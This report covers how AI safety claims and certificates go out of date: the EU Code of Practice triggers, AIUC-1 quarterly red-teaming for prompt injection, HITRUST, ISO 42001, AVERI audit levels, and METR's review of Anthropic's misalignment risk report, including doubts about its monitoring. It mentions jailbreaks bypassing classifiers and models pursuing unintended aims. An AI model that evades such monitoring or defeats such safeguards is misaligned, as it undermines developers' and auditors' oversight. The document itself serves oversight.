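General-purpose models such as Claude and GPT come under different rules. In July 2025 the European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety and security chapter covers the most capable models, which might, for example, help someone make a biological weapon. The developer sends the EU's AI Office a report that explains why it considers the model's risks acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning would no longer hold.

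Developers must update the report at least every six months for their most capable models. One exception is for models whose capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed since the last report. A developer could therefore skip the scheduled update for such a model even if attackers had improved greatly in the meantime.

A second rule can cover such cases by requiring the developer to update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the report's justification. The code's examples include further training, new tools, serious incidents or near misses, and developments that cast doubt on earlier evaluations.

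If a developer argues that its model is safe because of its classifiers, a universal jailbreak that defeats them clearly undermines the argument and should lead to an update, even though the code's examples don't mention new ways to bypass safeguards. A trick that extracts one harmful answer probably wouldn't. The code's trigger is broader than the Act's rule on substantial modification because it covers changes in what attackers can do as well as changes to the model.

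The developer decides what counts as material, as Anthropic does with its own triggers. If the developer included a numerical condition in its report, such as the 1.3 days per request in the safety case example, the AI Office could ask for the latest measurement and compare it with that number. Since August 2026, the Commission has had the power to fine developers and, in serious cases, to restrict or recall a model.

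### AIUC-1 and its quarterly tests

AIUC-1 has the shortest fixed retesting interval of the certificates in the table. AIUC reproduced the standard's requirements in its *Response to Consultation*, sent in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators. Outside experts must test an agent at least every three months for harmful answers, answers outside its job, invented facts and unauthorised use of tools. A flaw that the next test can detect would therefore be present for six weeks on average before that test.

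The AIUC-1 requirement that covers prompt injection and other adversarial attacks sets no testing interval, but the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group that contributed to the standard, describes quarterly red-teaming as part of certification. The certificate lasts 12 months, according to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a page from Fin, which sells customer-service agents.

*What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026) describes a certification process that usually takes four to eight weeks. AIUC looks for gaps in the company's protections and helps close them. It then attacks the company's agent with prompt injections and other methods. An outside auditor examines the evidence, and AIUC issues the certificate. Sigman works for Schellman, the first firm AIUC accredited to do these audits, so he has an interest in the scheme's success.

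AIUC has a larger conflict of interest. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security executive Zeltser points out that AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. He compares this to the credit rating agencies before 2008, which charged the companies they rated. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if certified agents caused losses.

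This reply is stronger if AIUC pays the claims itself. *AIUC-1 Explained*, by Mindgard, which sells AI security tests, reports that AIUC earns commission on another insurer's policies. If the other insurer bears most of the losses, a bad certificate mainly hurts AIUC's reputation and future commission. That still gives AIUC a reason to test carefully, but a weaker one than paying the claims would. Mindgard also lists a founder of Anthropic among AIUC's investors, a possible conflict of interest when AIUC tests an agent that runs on Claude.

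The company that wants the certificate chooses the auditor and the agent to be certified. Zeltser advises buyers to check that the audit covered the model version, tools and data they will use, and to ask for the results of the latest quarterly test. An agent with new tools can be riskier than the certified one even if it has the same name and model.

AIUC's advice to banks is more demanding than a fixed schedule. AIUC recommends reassessing an important agent when its model, instructions, tools or permissions change, and after a near miss or a change in "the threat environment". Banks would repeat only the tests that the change affects. AIUC discloses its commercial interest in this advice and warns that relying on a few testing firms could make many banks overconfident in the same way at the same time.

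*AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the AICPA, the American accountants' body behind the widely used SOC 2 security reports, joined AIUC in offering a certification. The partnership lets AIUC rely on a more established name than its own, but it doesn't by itself separate testing from insurance.

### HITRUST and ISO/IEC 42001

A HITRUST AI certificate is an addition to one of HITRUST's general security certificates and lasts as long as that certificate, either one year or two. Two-year certificates require a smaller interim check after the first year. HITRUST calls its requirements "threat-adaptive" because its staff compare them with reports of current attacks and revise those that no longer offer enough protection.

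These revisions help companies that apply later. A company that has already passed generally doesn't have to meet the new requirements until its next assessment, so a buyer should check which version it passed. HITRUST charges for its reports and software and approves the firms that carry out the assessments. Like AIUC, it earns more when more companies want certificates.

ISO/IEC 42001 covers how a company manages AI, including who is responsible for it and how the company assesses risks. A certified company can therefore still run an agent that a novice can hijack. The *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026), from India's accreditation board NABCB, makes the certifier responsible for granting, renewing and suspending certificates.

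Some certifiers of management systems have tried issuing one-year certificates within the usual three-year cycle, partly to ensure that clients paid for the next audit and partly to stop them misusing a three-year certificate. In March 2026, European Accreditation's *Question 51.7 Certification Documents and Consistency with Recertification Cycle* rejected this practice where the certificate omits the date that matches the three-year cycle. Three years is reasonable for a management structure, which changes slowly, but would be a poor choice for a claim that an agent resists prompt injection.

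### Proposals to audit frontier developers

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit launched in January 2026 by former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, wants outside auditors with access to confidential information to examine frontier developers. Its paper *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels. Auditors examine particular systems for a limited time at the first level, while at the fourth they continuously verify the developer's claims, using methods that would work even if the developer tried to deceive them. AVERI recommends the first level as a baseline for frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

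The levels would show readers how much an auditor could see, which a simple pass doesn't. But the fourth level is a long way off, and a time-limited audit at the first level goes out of date like any other certificate. AVERI depends on donations and doesn't sell audits, so it has a smaller financial interest than AIUC or HITRUST, although its influence would grow if governments required audits.

### What METR found in a dated risk claim

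METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has already reviewed a claim of this kind. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, concludes that the company's models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as of July. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. The previous rating was "very low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) on the security blog rud.is.

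The claim concerned the models' own behaviour, not people who jailbreak them, so METR's findings can't show how well Anthropic's safeguards resist misuse. They do show what outsiders can learn by checking a developer's reasoning. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted the review but did neither. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) calls this type of work "confirmation", in which the assessor checks whether the developer's evidence supports its conclusion.

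Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

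How long a low risk rating stays useful depends on why it is low. A developer can often carry good safeguards over to its next model, but a rating that is low because the model can't do much damage provides little reassurance about a more capable successor. A reader who sees only the word "low" can't tell which reason applies.

The review appeared on 20 October, about three months after the date of the claim. A reviewer who takes that long may finish just before Anthropic's next report replaces the one under review.

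METR's other reviews concerned the risk that AI will automate research and development. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion that this risk was very low. METR had extensive access to confidential data for the August report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the July models posed a low risk but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

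Greater access also made the evidence harder to publish. In a companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it might help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that evidence had been redacted. That is a reasonable compromise, but readers have to trust METR's judgement, much as chip buyers trust a laboratory.

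### How often is it worth retesting?

More frequent tests find flaws sooner, but each one costs money. Suppose a test costs *c*, new flaws appear at a rate of λ per year, and each causes harm at a rate of *h* per year until a test finds it. If tests take place every *T* years and always find the flaw, the expected yearly cost of testing and harm together is

*c*/*T* + λ*hT*/2,

which is lowest when *T* = √(2*c*/λ*h*). The figures below are invented.

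| Situation | Test cost | New flaws per year | Harm per flaw, per year undetected | Cheapest interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that handles large payments | $50,000 | 2 | $1 million | 12 weeks |
| Same agent, attackers five times as fast | $50,000 | 10 | $1 million | 5 weeks |
| Same agent, ten times cheaper tests | $5,000 | 2 | $1 million | 4 weeks |
| Agent that books appointments | $50,000 | 2 | $50,000 | 1 year |

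If attackers become five times as fast, the cheapest interval between tests shrinks only by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. The company tests more often but also accepts more harm. Keeping the harm constant would take five times as many tests.

A single retesting interval for every product would favour large firms. Quarterly tests at $50,000 each cost $200,000 a year, which is 4% of revenue for a company that earns $5 million and 0.004% for one that earns $5 billion. For the appointment agent, quarterly testing would roughly double the combined cost of tests and harm, from $100,000 to about $212,000. The interval should therefore depend on how much damage an agent could do, so a small company whose agent can move millions of dollars still needs frequent tests.

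Long certificates make it easier for buyers and insurers to plan. A hospital that spends a year choosing and installing a system needs some confidence that the certificate won't lapse before the system is running. An insurer that sells a one-year policy has to set its price at the start, and can't easily change it if the customer fails a test in the third month. But a four-year certificate doesn't guarantee that the system will stay secure for four years.

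Certifiers could issue a certificate lasting several years for things that change slowly, such as a company's procedures for reporting incidents and installing fixes. They could report resistance to attack separately, in a dated result that states the attackers' budget and methods and goes out of date within months. Insurers could then specify in the policy from the start what happens after a failed test, for example by giving the customer 30 days to repair the agent before cover for that kind of attack stops.
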